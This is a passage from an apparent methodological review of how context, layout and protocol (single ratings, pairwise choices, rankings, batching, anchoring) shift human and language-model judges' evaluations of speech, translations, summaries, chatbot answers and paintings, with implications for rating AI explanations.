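In the same project's Tamil MUSHRA test, human recordings averaged 85.2 and the synthetic voice StyleTTS2 averaged 71.4. But when 15 listeners compared the two in pairs without knowing which was which, they slightly preferred StyleTTS2, by 0.24 points (±0.09) on a scale from −3 to 3.

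Varadhan and colleagues argue that listeners who know which clip is the reference mark down anything that differs from it, even a voice that sounds just as natural. When other listeners took the test without a labelled reference, the gap shrank from 13.8 points to 2.1. The human recordings still scored higher, so the label accounts for most of the gap but not for the reversal. The remaining difference could come from the listeners or from the switch from absolute ratings to a relative judgement.

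Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, found that the order of two codecs, programs that compress speech for transmission, changed with the test format. They ran a standard MUSHRA test, a MOS test, and a new format in which listeners rate one codec at a time next to a fixed reference and anchor. Stablecodec scored above ESC in the standard MUSHRA test, where listeners rated the codecs side by side, but below ESC in the other two. A repeat of the new format also placed Stablecodec below ESC.

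When Lechler and Balić replaced the anchor in the new format with a better one, Stablecodec moved ahead of ESC there too, and the codecs' scores fell overall. The researchers suspect that the poorer anchor's particular faults had made Stablecodec sound worse, but they can't explain why ESC also came out ahead in the MOS test. The MOS listeners heard a clip of the anchor's type among their control questions, so it may have influenced them as well.

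Such reversals were an exception in the study. In another experiment, with four codecs, scores from the new format and standard MUSHRA differed by at most 0.53 points out of 100. Some of that agreement resulted from rescaling, because Lechler and Balić had adjusted the new format's scores to match the standard test's averages for the anchor and the reference.

### Which findings apply to explanations

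Scores for explanations should depend on the other systems in the test at least as strongly as scores for speech do. Listeners have heard human speech all their lives, and that experience probably kept ratings high in the tests with only good voices. Most raters of explanations have no comparable standard, so the other explanations in the set may affect their scores more.

The choice of systems to compare should also stretch or squeeze the score differences between explanations. Cooper and Yamagishi advise researchers who want to separate close competitors to keep the range of quality small, and to accept that the weakest system may get a low score even if it is good. Including an empty one-line reason as a baseline in a study of explanations widens that range, so the serious systems may all get high scores that are too close to tell apart.

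The size of the shifts is less likely to carry over to ratings of explanations. Listeners in the MOS experiments rated about 180 short clips, enough to learn the range of the set thoroughly. Someone who rates eight explanations sees far fewer examples, although showing them side by side makes their range visible at once.

Audio tests probably understate the risk that systems will change order when people rate explanations. In Zieliński's experiment, the versions differed only in how much of the high frequencies remained, and items that vary in one way should keep their order whatever else is in the set. Synthetic voices vary in more than one way. In the Hindi test, dull-sounding human speech outscored the three original systems, apparently because its rhythm and intonation were natural. But sound quality is closer to a single dimension than the quality of explanations, where completeness,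 clarity and caution often conflict. Both reversals between test formats involved items that may have differed in kind as well as in overall quality.

A fuller explanation can reveal what a shorter one leaves out, but playing a second audio clip seldom reveals what is missing from the first. The exception is a reference recording. Lechler and Balić point out that without one, listeners don't notice when a system produces clear, natural speech that is wrong. Similarly, a rater who reads only the shorter reason about vitamin C doesn't notice what it omits, and most studies of explanations have no equivalent of the reference recording to compare it with.

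## Text evaluations that compare ratings given alone, ratings in pairs and rankings

Several research groups have given the same texts to raters under more than one protocol. The texts were chatbot answers, translations, restaurant descriptions and news summaries, and one further study used paintings. None of the studies used explanations of an AI system's output. Most of them change both the layout and the type of response, because their raters score texts one at a time but rank or choose between texts they see together.

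### Ratings compared with choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to a wide range of instructions. The human part of the study used 500 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same instruction. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or "equal". Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the judgments of three. Each worker in the first group gave about 300 ratings, so this was sequential presentation, not strictly separate evaluation.

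To compare the protocols, Bansal and colleagues turned the ratings into verdicts: if answer 1 scored 5 and answer 2 scored 4, answer 1 won. The cells show the percentage of the 500 pairs:

| Verdict from the ratings | Choice: equal | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | **13.3** | 12.4 | 15.1 | 40.8 |
| Answer 1 | 8.2 | **13.1** | 7.8 | 29.1 |
| Answer 2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | **14.2** | 30.0 |
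| Total | 30.9 | 32.0 | 37.1 | |

The verdicts matched in the three bold cells, which add up to 40.6%. (The introduction to the paper puts the human mismatch at 58% and that of the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo at 59.4%, but the tables have these figures the other way round.)

Two protocols that had nothing to do with each other would also match sometimes. Multiplying the totals for each verdict gives the expected rate:

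0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 = 0.33

The observed agreement rate is 7.6 points above the rate expected by chance. With 500 pairs, that is more than three standard errors, so the protocols' results are related, but only weakly. Their agreement is 0.11 on the usual scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Ratings of single answers and choices between two answers disagreed for 59.4% of pairs. In about three-quarters of these mismatches, or 45.0% of all pairs, one protocol produced a winner and the other a tie. One answer won on ratings and lost in the choice in only 14.2% of pairs. Where both protocols produced a winner, the winner was the same 66% of the time, against 50% by chance.

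Some of the ties may come from rounding. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between workers, they averaged three ratings and rounded to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 both became 5, and a small preference was recorded as a tie.

The workers also differed between the protocols, so the mismatch includes ordinary disagreement between people. A separate analysis by Bansal and colleagues allows a rough check on how much. They compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others who made the same comparisons, counting half a point when only one side answered "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so changing both the protocol and the workers produced about as much disagreement as changing the worker alone. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the table combines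 three workers on each side, and their joint verdicts should be steadier than one person's. Changing the protocol may well have had some effect, but much of the 59.4% mismatch is probably people disagreeing about close pairs.

Many of the pairs were close. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, and about 80% of answers received ratings above 4. Among the pairs where one answer was rated higher, the average gap between the two ratings was largest when that answer was also chosen over the other.

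Bansal and colleagues also asked some workers to explain their verdicts, to learn whether people attend to different qualities in the two layouts. The examples conflict. In the paper's abstract, people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when they compare. In a later example, workers who compared two answers preferred the denser one, while those who rated it alone marked it down for its density. Hsee's evaluability hypothesis predicts that some qualities matter more in comparison, but these examples are too few and too inconsistent to show which.

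### Scoring both answers together

The paper comes closest to isolating the effect of layout in a short appendix. Bansal and colleagues collected a third set of data using absolute ratings in joint evaluation, where raters saw both answers and scored each from 1 to 7, the same scale as in the first set. When the researchers converted the first and third sets into verdicts, the verdicts differed in 58% of 500 comparisons.

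Raters gave scores in both cases, so the switch from scores to choices can't explain this mismatch. It is also almost as large as the 59.4% mismatch between ratings and choices. Seeing the answers together may cause most of the difference, whether raters then score them or choose between them. It is also possible that two batches of ratings on close pairs would differ this much under any layout.

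The appendix doesn't give enough information to choose between these readings. It doesn't identify the raters, and "annotators" in this paper can mean either people or a language model. It gives a single percentage, without average scores or a breakdown into ties and reversals, so we can't tell whether joint evaluation raised or lowered the ratings. The most useful missing figure is the mismatch between two rounds of one-at-a-time ratings. If that were also near 58%, the layout would have had no visible effect, whereas a figure of 40% would suggest that the layout explained much of the mismatch.

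The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they score answers in pairs. This is plausible, but the appendix includes no test of it.

### When the protocol favours one model

Disagreement over single answers matters less if each model still gets a fair average. Bansal and colleagues tested this by training two reward models, programs that predict how much raters will like an answer. One was trained on ratings and the other on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. Human workers then judged the selected answers against those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A win counted as one point and a tie as half.

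The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca-7B's win rate:

| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | +5.3 | **+11.2** |
| Rating each answer | **+5.0** | +4.3 |

Under each protocol, the reward model trained on data from that protocol produced the larger gain, although the two gains were almost equal when people rated the answers. The pattern was the same when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. If comparing answers brings out certain qualities, a reward model trained on comparisons should learn to give weight to those qualities, and people who compare answers should notice them again.

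The two reward models rank in a different order in each row, but the evidence for a reversal is weak. With 553 instructions, the standard error of the difference between two win rates is about three percentage points, or somewhat less because both models answered the same instructions. The lead of 5.9 points in the first row is about two standard errors, and the lead of 0.7 points in the second is far less than one. The gap changes by 6.6 points between the rows, which is about 1.6 of its own standard errors by the same rough estimate.

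Ties are unlikely to explain the change. Ratings probably produced more ties than choices did, which should have pulled win rates towards 50% and shrunk both models' gains. But the model trained on ratings gained about the same under either protocol.

### Marking errors in one translation or two

Translation researchers get steadier results with a more detailed method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator marks each error and records its type and severity. A minor error usually adds 1 point and a major one 5, so a lower score is better. The translator never has to decide what score a "good" translation should get.

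*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three protocols. Translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or said which of two side-by-side translations was better without marking errors. The texts were news passages translated from Chinese to English and from English to German. The same three translators judged each passage under all three protocols, which avoids the main weakness of the chatbot study.

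| Measure | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between translators, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between translators, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Shared errors marked the same way, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
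| Shared errors marked the same way, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |

Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose with side-by-side marking but stayed low. The last two rows show part of the reason for the rise. Two systems often make the same mistake in the same words. Translators who saw one translation at a time frequently marked the mistake in one and missed it in the other, so only one system lost points for it.

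In the Chinese–English test, translators also marked more major accuracy errors when they saw two translations side by side. Some of these errors had already been marked under a different label, but when Song and colleagues reviewed 50 passages from one system, they found many that nobody had marked before. Similarly, in the vitamin C example, the fuller reason shows the reader what the shorter one leaves out.

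Ties became more common when raters compared outputs, whereas in the chatbot study they were more common in the ratings. The difference probably comes from the scales. Answers rated from 1 to 7 often get the same number, but lists of weighted errors seldom add up to the same total. The number of ties, and any mismatch that consists mainly of ties, therefore depends heavily on how finely the raters can score.

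On single passages the protocols still differed a good deal. Song and colleagues counted how often two protocols gave the same verdict on a pair of translations, including ties:

- Changing only the layout, from one translation to two, left 63.5% of verdicts the same.
- Changing only the task, from marking errors to choosing, left 62.8% the same.
- Changing both left 55.4% the same.

If wins were split evenly between the systems, chance would give roughly 40%. The layout and the task seem to matter about equally. But the translators never repeated a protocol, so some of these differences would have appeared even if the protocol had stayed the same.

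#### How firm is the finding that system scores stayed stable?

Nine of the ten system pairs kept the same order under all three protocols. In the tenth, ONLINE-A beat ONLINE-Y in both kinds of error marking but lost when translators only chose between the two. That loss was not significant (p = 0.26), so it is not firm evidence of a reversal. GPT4-5shot appeared in two English–German pairs and scored −0.29 in one and −0.31 in the other. Song and colleagues conclude that side-by-side marking doesn't distort an individual system's score.

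The repeated system, GPT4-5shot, is a weak test of that conclusion because its two companions, ONLINE-W and a human translation, were almost equally good. Their scores were within 0.03 of each other under either form of marking. With a strength of 0.3, the contrast formula predicts that such a small difference between companions would move a score by about 0.01. A useful test would also have put GPT4-5shot beside a poor system such as NLLB_BLEU, which scored 0.87 in the same experiment. The formula predicts that replacing ONLINE-W with a companion like that would shift GPT4-5shot's score by more than 0.3.

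Standardising the scores could also hide an effect. Song and colleagues adjusted each translator's error scores for that person's average and spread. If translators had marked twice as many errors of every kind in every translation, the adjusted scores would be the same. Stable adjusted scores therefore show only that the systems kept their relative positions.

The translators marked single translations in 2023, for another project, and did the side-by-side work in 2024, so they may have become more careful or more lenient in between. The delay could explain part of the improvement in marking shared errors, since a smaller improvement also appeared between systems that the translators never saw side by side. In 2023, the same people marked all the systems' translations of a document, so the earlier protocol was sequential presentation, and some contrast may already have affected its scores.

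The pairs with the largest gaps provide a better test, because contrast should widen them most. The gaps below are in adjusted points, and the prediction again assumes a contrast strength of 0.3 and no contrast when translators saw one translation at a time:

| Pair | Gap, one at a time | Predicted gap, side by side | Observed gap, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONLINE-W and NLLB_Greedy, Chinese–English | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
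| ONLINE-M and NLLB_BLEU, Chinese–English | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Lan-BridgeMT and NLLB_BLEU, English–German | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Two of the three gaps shrank, and the average gap across all ten pairs was 0.14 in both layouts. Standardising removes a stretch that affects all of a translator's scores equally, but it should not hide a widening mainly between the two members of a pair. The result is therefore evidence against strong contrast in this kind of marking, although the original claim is based on a weaker check.

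Marking errors is probably less affected by contrast with other texts than rating helpfulness is. A translator can check a sentence against the source text, and a wrong number is an error regardless of what is shown beside it. Asking raters to list what an explanation leaves out might make their judgments stable in some of the same way, provided they can see the evidence the system used.

### Rating several texts together

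*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) compared three protocols for judging short descriptions that three systems had generated from structured data. Three crowd workers judged each of 100 outputs per system. The first protocol used a six-point scale. The second used magnitude estimation, in which the worker sees a reference sentence with a fixed number, say 100, and gives 200 to a sentence that seems twice as good. The third, RankME, also used magnitude estimation, but workers judged all the systems' sentences relative to each other.

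Moving from the second protocol to the third therefore changes the companions but keeps the same kind of number. The table gives the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters that is 1 when they agree perfectly:

| Criterion | How workers judged the criteria | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | All in one task | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
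| | In separate tasks | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | All in one task | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| | In separate tasks | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | All in one task | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| | In separate tasks | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

When workers judged one criterion per task, RankME gave the highest agreement on all three criteria. The improvement was largest for naturalness and smallest for informativeness, which workers could check against the input data. This is consistent with comparison helping mainly with qualities that are hard to judge alone. But when workers judged all three criteria in one task, agreement on overall quality was lower with RankME than with plain magnitude estimation, and the six-point scale gave the highest agreement on informativeness.

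Grouping the questions also changed what "overall quality" meant. On the six-point scale, when workers answered all the questions in one task, quality ratings correlated with naturalness (0.54) but not with informativeness (0.00). When they answered in separate tasks, quality correlated with informativeness (0.54) but not with naturalness (−0.01). The drop for naturalness is hard to interpret because workers in the separate task rated it without seeing the input data and hardly agreed with each other. Even so, a system that writes smoothly but leaves things out could do better when the questions are grouped than when they are separate, with no change in the texts or in the other systems.

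No two protocols produced significant but conflicting orders on the same criterion, but they differed in which systems they could separate. On overall quality, RankME put Slug2Slug ahead of TGen and TGen ahead of the Sheffield system, while the other two protocols left the top two tied. On informativeness, only plain magnitude estimation separated all three. On naturalness, only the six-point scale found any difference, and it placed TGen last.

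RankME becomes harder to use as the number of systems grows, because nobody can compare dozens of texts at once. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, used it for a competition with many systems and showed workers five outputs at a time, so the outputs that appeared together varied from one set to the next. Systems based on neural networks generally did well on naturalness, but some hand-built systems beat some of them on overall quality. Such trade-offs make reversals between layouts possible.

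#### Rankings without ties

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found that the better protocol depends on what people are asked to judge. They used 100 news articles, each with four system summaries and one reference summary. In one study, people rated summaries from 1 to 7. In another, they ranked the five summaries of the same article without ties. The researchers ran both studies twice, once for coherence and once for repetition, with 60 people each time.

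| System | Coherence, rating | Coherence, mean rank | Repetition, rating | Repetition, mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 5.25 | 1.73 | 5.85 | 2.88 |
| PG | 4.81 | 2.68 | 5.63 | 2.92 |
| Reference summary | 4.33 | 3.31 | 6.14 | 2.41 |
| ASR | 4.17 | 3.17 | 4.88 | 3.51 |
| Seneca | 3.52 | 4.11 | 5.16 | 3.27 |

Higher ratings and lower ranks are better. The two protocols put the systems in the same order on repetition. On coherence, they differ only in the order of the reference summary and ASR, which were too close to separate under either protocol.

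Ranking raised agreement on the coherence of single summaries from an alpha of 0.22 to 0.43, but lowered agreement on repetition from 0.27 to 0.18. Most summaries repeated nothing and received a 7, so people who had to rank them were often putting identical cases in an arbitrary order. Steen and Markert report that some participants complained about this. The same could happen if a researcher asks for a strict ranking of explanations by factual accuracy when nearly all of them are accurate.

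Steen and Markert also divided the judgements into two halves that shared neither raters nor articles, and compared the systems' averages. The correlation between halves was at least 0.91 for every combination of protocol and question, so the averages were stable even where people hardly agreed about single summaries. But with only five systems, one very good or very bad system can produce a high correlation by itself, so this doesn't show that close systems would keep their order.

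### The same experts under both protocols

Apart from the translators, the raters in these studies either changed between protocols or may have changed. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, kept the people the same but studied paintings, so their results bear on explanations only indirectly. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, then compared pairs of paintings on the same qualities. (The paper describes the chatbot study as another case of the same annotators using both protocols, which is a mistake.)

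The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (Kendall's W = 0.80) than when they came from ratings (0.70). Part of this difference may come from the amount of data, because each expert saw each painting in about 24 comparisons but usually rated it only once per quality. The comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about seven.

In a fairer test, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into a verdict on each pair of paintings the expert had compared directly. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared the paintings and on 29% when the verdicts came from ratings. After allowing for chance, agreement was 0.37 for direct comparison and 0.31 for ratings. Direct comparison still produced more agreement, but by a smaller absolute margin.

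The experts always rated first, rested for two days and then compared, so knowing the paintings already may have helped them with the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues chose this order to keep the comparisons from influencing the ratings, and they acknowledge that familiarity may have had some effect. They could have measured that effect by having half the experts compare first.

Comparison helped most with judging overall quality and artistic conception, and least with colour. Like the result for naturalness in RankME, this fits the idea that people need a comparison most when a quality is vague.

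The experts used the scale differently, even though they all saw reference paintings for the different score levels before starting and could look at them again at any time. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Lay raters of explanations are unlikely to be more consistent than these art specialists, even with examples to refer to.

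Zhao and colleagues also had each expert judge 30 pairs twice. Depending on the expert, the second verdict matched the first 78% to 93% of the time. These repeats show how often people contradict themselves when the presentation stays the same, a baseline that the chatbot and translation studies lack.

### Why averages can agree when single verdicts do not

Two protocols can disagree about many texts and still put the systems in the same order. Suppose system A's text beats system B's in 60% of pairs under each protocol, and the two verdicts on any pair are independent. The verdicts match with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, barely above chance. But over 500 pairs, A's lead is more than four standard errors under each protocol, so both will almost certainly put A first.

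The other rows use the same method with different invented win rates:

| A's win rate, rated one at a time | A's win rate, compared side by side | Matching verdicts on single pairs | Result after 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% | Both protocols put A first almost every time |
| 52% | 52% | 50% | The protocols disagree about 30% of the time |
| 55% | 45% | 49.5% | A wins one and B the other about 98% of the time |

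The share of matching verdicts barely changes from row to row, although the first row is harmless and the last is a true order reversal. An evaluator therefore can't use a figure such as 40.6% to determine whether the order of two systems depends on the protocol, and needs the systems' averages under each protocol instead.

Averaging removes disagreement that affects both systems equally, such as a rater's slip or a difference in taste unrelated to which system wrote the text. The remaining risk is then that the systems are too close, as in the second row. The changes of order in these studies seem to fit that case, because ONLINE-A and ONLINE-Y, the reference summary and ASR, and the two reward models were all close under at least one protocol.

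Averaging over claims doesn't help when a protocol consistently favours what one system does. The reward models may be a mild case of this, since each had learned to pick answers that suited one protocol. Explanation systems could easily differ in the same way. If one system always adds a caveat, like the fuller reason about vitamin C, and raters value it only when comparing explanations, collecting more claims will only make the reversal clearer.

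## Language models as raters

A person who has read an explanation beside others can't later rate it as if they had never seen them. Researchers therefore usually ask one group to rate an item alone and another to rate it beside others, so part of any shift in scores may come from differences between the groups. Language models, which evaluators now widely use as raters, or "judges", avoid this problem. Each request to a model is independent of earlier ones unless the researcher includes them in the prompt, so the same judge can score the same item both ways, as often as the researcher likes.

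The test still needs a baseline, because a model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, found that averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 instead of using one raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, even at temperature zero, which should remove randomness. This improvement means that the eight scores were not always identical.

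### One answer with and without its peers

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) held an answer fixed and changed only what the judge saw. A model answered a question, read the answers of six invented people, and answered again in one to three sentences. Judges rated this final answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once by itself and once with the six people's answers shown. Those six answers were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split. The questions came from three standard tests, 500 from each.

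For each judge, the researchers estimated a coefficient that is positive if correct peers raise the rating and wrong peers lower it. A positive value looks like assimilation to the peers' quality, and a negative one looks like contrast.

| Judge | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | ARC-Challenge (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
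| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | – | – |

These are changes in log-odds, not rating points. On TruthfulQA, six correct peers multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.9 for Mistral and by 0.72 for Gemma. The coefficients of the first four judges on that test average 0.02, so an evaluator who pooled their ratings would have seen almost no effect. (The two GPT coefficients come from separate calculations, so their sizes aren't directly comparable with the others.)

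The negative values are not clear evidence of contrast, because the calculation ignores whether the answer agreed with the peers. Correct peers may have lowered some ratings by exposing a mistake. Such information can strongly affect these judges' ratings. The average gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers grew from 1.59 points to 3.30 when the prompt included the correct answer.

### Twenty-five items in one prompt

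Evaluators often ask a model to judge many items in one prompt to save money. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested whether its verdict on an item depends on the rest of the batch. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 items for each of three tasks: harm in social-media comments, the correctness of short student answers, and the star ratings of reviews. Each model judged every item alone and in several random batches of 25.

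In one example, Qwen3-4B marked a student's answer correct when rating it alone, only partly correct in two batches, and correct again in a third. Moving an item to a different random batch changed 11 to 22% of the yes-or-no decisions on harm and student answers, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction did. With four larger models, a new batch changed 6 to 15% of decisions.

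AUROC, a standard measure of how well verdicts match human labels (1 is perfect), would not have revealed these changes. It differed by at most 0.033 between batches and single items, because some items moved up while others moved down. Random noise doesn't fully explain the changes. The majority verdict from fifteen random batches still disagreed with the single-item verdict on 8.4 to 17.8% of decisions. If batching only added noise, the majority should have matched the single-item verdict much more closely.

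Star ratings were far steadier. The written rating changed for 16 to 21% of reviews, but only 2.9 to 3.9% of decisions about them changed. Models can usually tell how many stars a review goes with, but harm and partial correctness are harder to judge. The helpfulness of an explanation is probably closer to these harder cases.

Counts of changed decisions show that context matters, but not whether a verdict moved towards or away from the companions. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found evidence of contrast in a similar layout. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals immediately after a rejection and 66.6% immediately after an acceptance.

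Part of that 6.4-point gap arises because every batch contains the same 30 proposals, so the ones that remain after an acceptance are slightly weaker on average. This alone could produce a gap of at most 1/29, or about 3.4 points. The confidence interval for the observed gap runs from 3.9 to 8.9 points, so some contrast seems to remain. Li and Ding also fitted a model that accounts for each proposal's quality. In that model, all three judges were less likely to accept a proposal immediately after accepting another. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude, acceptances further back mattered too.

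### Companions and position

A new random batch changes which other items are in the prompt, their order, and the item's own position. Xie and Alanwar separated these effects by varying some while holding the others fixed. Most of the variation came from order and position. The choice of other items, averaged over all orders and positions, accounted for only 11 to 22% of the variation in the scores underlying the decisions.

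That share is enough to change many decisions, because the number of changed decisions grows roughly with the square root of the variation that context adds. For a threshold in the middle of the scores, context that contributes 1% of the total variation changes 4.5% of decisions, and context that contributes 10% changes 14.4%. By the same rule, removing every effect of order and position would still leave about a third to a half of the changes (√0.11 = 0.33 and √0.22 = 0.47). Xie and Alanwar approximated this by judging each batch in nine different orders and taking the majority verdict, and between 52 and 60% of the changes remained. Shuffling a fixed set of explanations therefore reduces the problem but can't remove the influence of the set.

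The other items in a batch affect a model's judgment of an item both through their text and through the verdicts the model has already written about them. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7 to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts changed 9 to 26%. Reordering the other items changed only 4.0% of decisions in the first position, where the model has not yet written a verdict, compared with 9.9 to 11.8% in the other positions tested.

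A longer prompt could also change a score, regardless of what the extra text says. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) tests this with passages retrieved to answer questions. A model scored the same passage alone, with nine real candidates, and with nine unrelated passages of matching length. Scoring ten real candidates together improved the results, and nearly all the improvement came from the other candidates' content. Prompt length and the passage's position had little effect.

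Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two Llama 3 models rank three chatbot answers, then replaced the third answer while keeping the first two in place. This reversed the ranking of the two unchanged answers in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger. When the replaced answer came first in the prompt, the figures rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. This may be because the models process text from left to right, so an answer at the start can influence how they process everything after it.

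### Ratings that straighten out

The other items shown alongside an item can also change the spacing of a whole set of ratings. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. Two models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the amounts in three layouts, with 30 simulated participants for each. In a second task, they rated rises and falls in share prices.

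The researchers fitted curves in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to some power. A power of 1 gives a straight line, so doubling the amount doubles the rating, while a power near 0 means the amount hardly affects the rating.

| Layout | Power, money | Power, share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Each outcome alone | about 0.16–0.20 | about 0.26–0.43 |
| One at a time, with the model's earlier ratings in view | about 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
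| All outcomes in one prompt | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

Doubling an amount raised its rating by only 12 to 15% when the models rated each amount alone, but by 83 to 97% when they rated all the amounts together. This looks more like an effect of evaluability than of contrast or assimilation, because the ratings didn't simply move away from their neighbours or towards them. A model reports a strong feeling when shown only £5, but leaves room for a higher rating when it is also shown £10.

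The one-prompt layout also made the models answer with a list, which might by itself encourage them to spread out the numbers. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the models in the middle row gave one rating at a time and their curves still straightened. The material varies in only one way, so the study can't show whether joint evaluation would reverse the order of two explanations when one is more complete and the other is clearer.

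### Irrelevant features in comparisons

Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings disagreed with its choices about as often as people's did. Tripathi and colleagues asked whether judges are easier to mislead when they rate answers or when they choose between them. They used answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that six chatbots had answered. The four judges were a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. Each judge first compared two answers, either by choosing the better one or by scoring each separately from 1 to 7. Another model, instructed not to change the facts, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the judge compared the pair again.

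Rewriting the answer reversed about 35% of the judges' choices but only about 9% of the preferences implied by their scores. The three features had almost equal effects, and the results varied little between judges, from 32 to 38% for choices and from 9 to 10% for score-based preferences.

Comparison here changes which qualities affect the judgment, which is different from contrast or assimilation. As with irrelevant neuroscience, it may draw attention to whatever differs between two answers, in this case mainly the tone. The frequency of ties on another set of answers, designed to follow their instructions equally well, supports this reading. When the judges scored those answers separately, they gave identical scores 85 to 93% of the time. When they compared them, they declared a tie only 2 to 7% of the time, even though the prompt offered that option.

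As in most of the text evaluations, the layout and the type of response changed together, so either could explain the difference between 35% and 9%. Rewriting an answer in any style might also reverse some close choices, and a neutral rewrite would show how many. Even so, when the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, those chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on choices and moved less in one based on scores.

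### Earlier scores and scored examples

Judges often see an earlier score for the item itself, for instance when a system keeps revising an answer until it passes. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges rate 20 fixed texts (summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers) from 0 to 5. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the scoring rules. In others, the researchers also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which they had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4.

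All eight judges gave lower average ratings when they saw an earlier score, though the drop for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.01 points and could be chance. For the others, it ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate also fell by 22 percentage points. The earlier scores were low and the texts fairly good, so the lower ratings were closer to the earlier scores, as in assimilation.

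If an earlier score simply pulls a new rating towards it, a more distant score should move the rating further, but the evidence for this is mixed. When GPT-4.1 rated one piece of creative writing, earlier scores between 1.0 and 3.9 all lowered its rating by about the same amount, from 5.00 to an average of 4.36. Calling the text a revision, without giving a score, was enough to lower the rating to 4.80. For one of the summaries, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's rating by 0.27 points. Part of the effect may be that any failing score suggests something is wrong with the text. The experiment did not include high earlier scores, which would help to settle this.

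Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. On that summary, the earlier scores lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to ignore them and 0.63 with a request to reason step by step. When GPT-4.1 sorted commercial messages into compliance categories, a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, but the warning eliminated that drop.

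A scored example of a different item is closer to the reference items used in audio tests. Lail and Markham put such an example in the prompt when GPT-5.4 scored four answers to a question separately, from 1 to 10. The judge was right if it gave the best answer the highest score, with no tie. Over about 1,700 questions, accuracy was 71.7% without an example, 72.4% with a good one and 73.8% with a bad one. When they averaged eight scores for each answer, examples made almost no difference. Accuracy was 81.5% without an example and between 81.0% and 81.7% with one.

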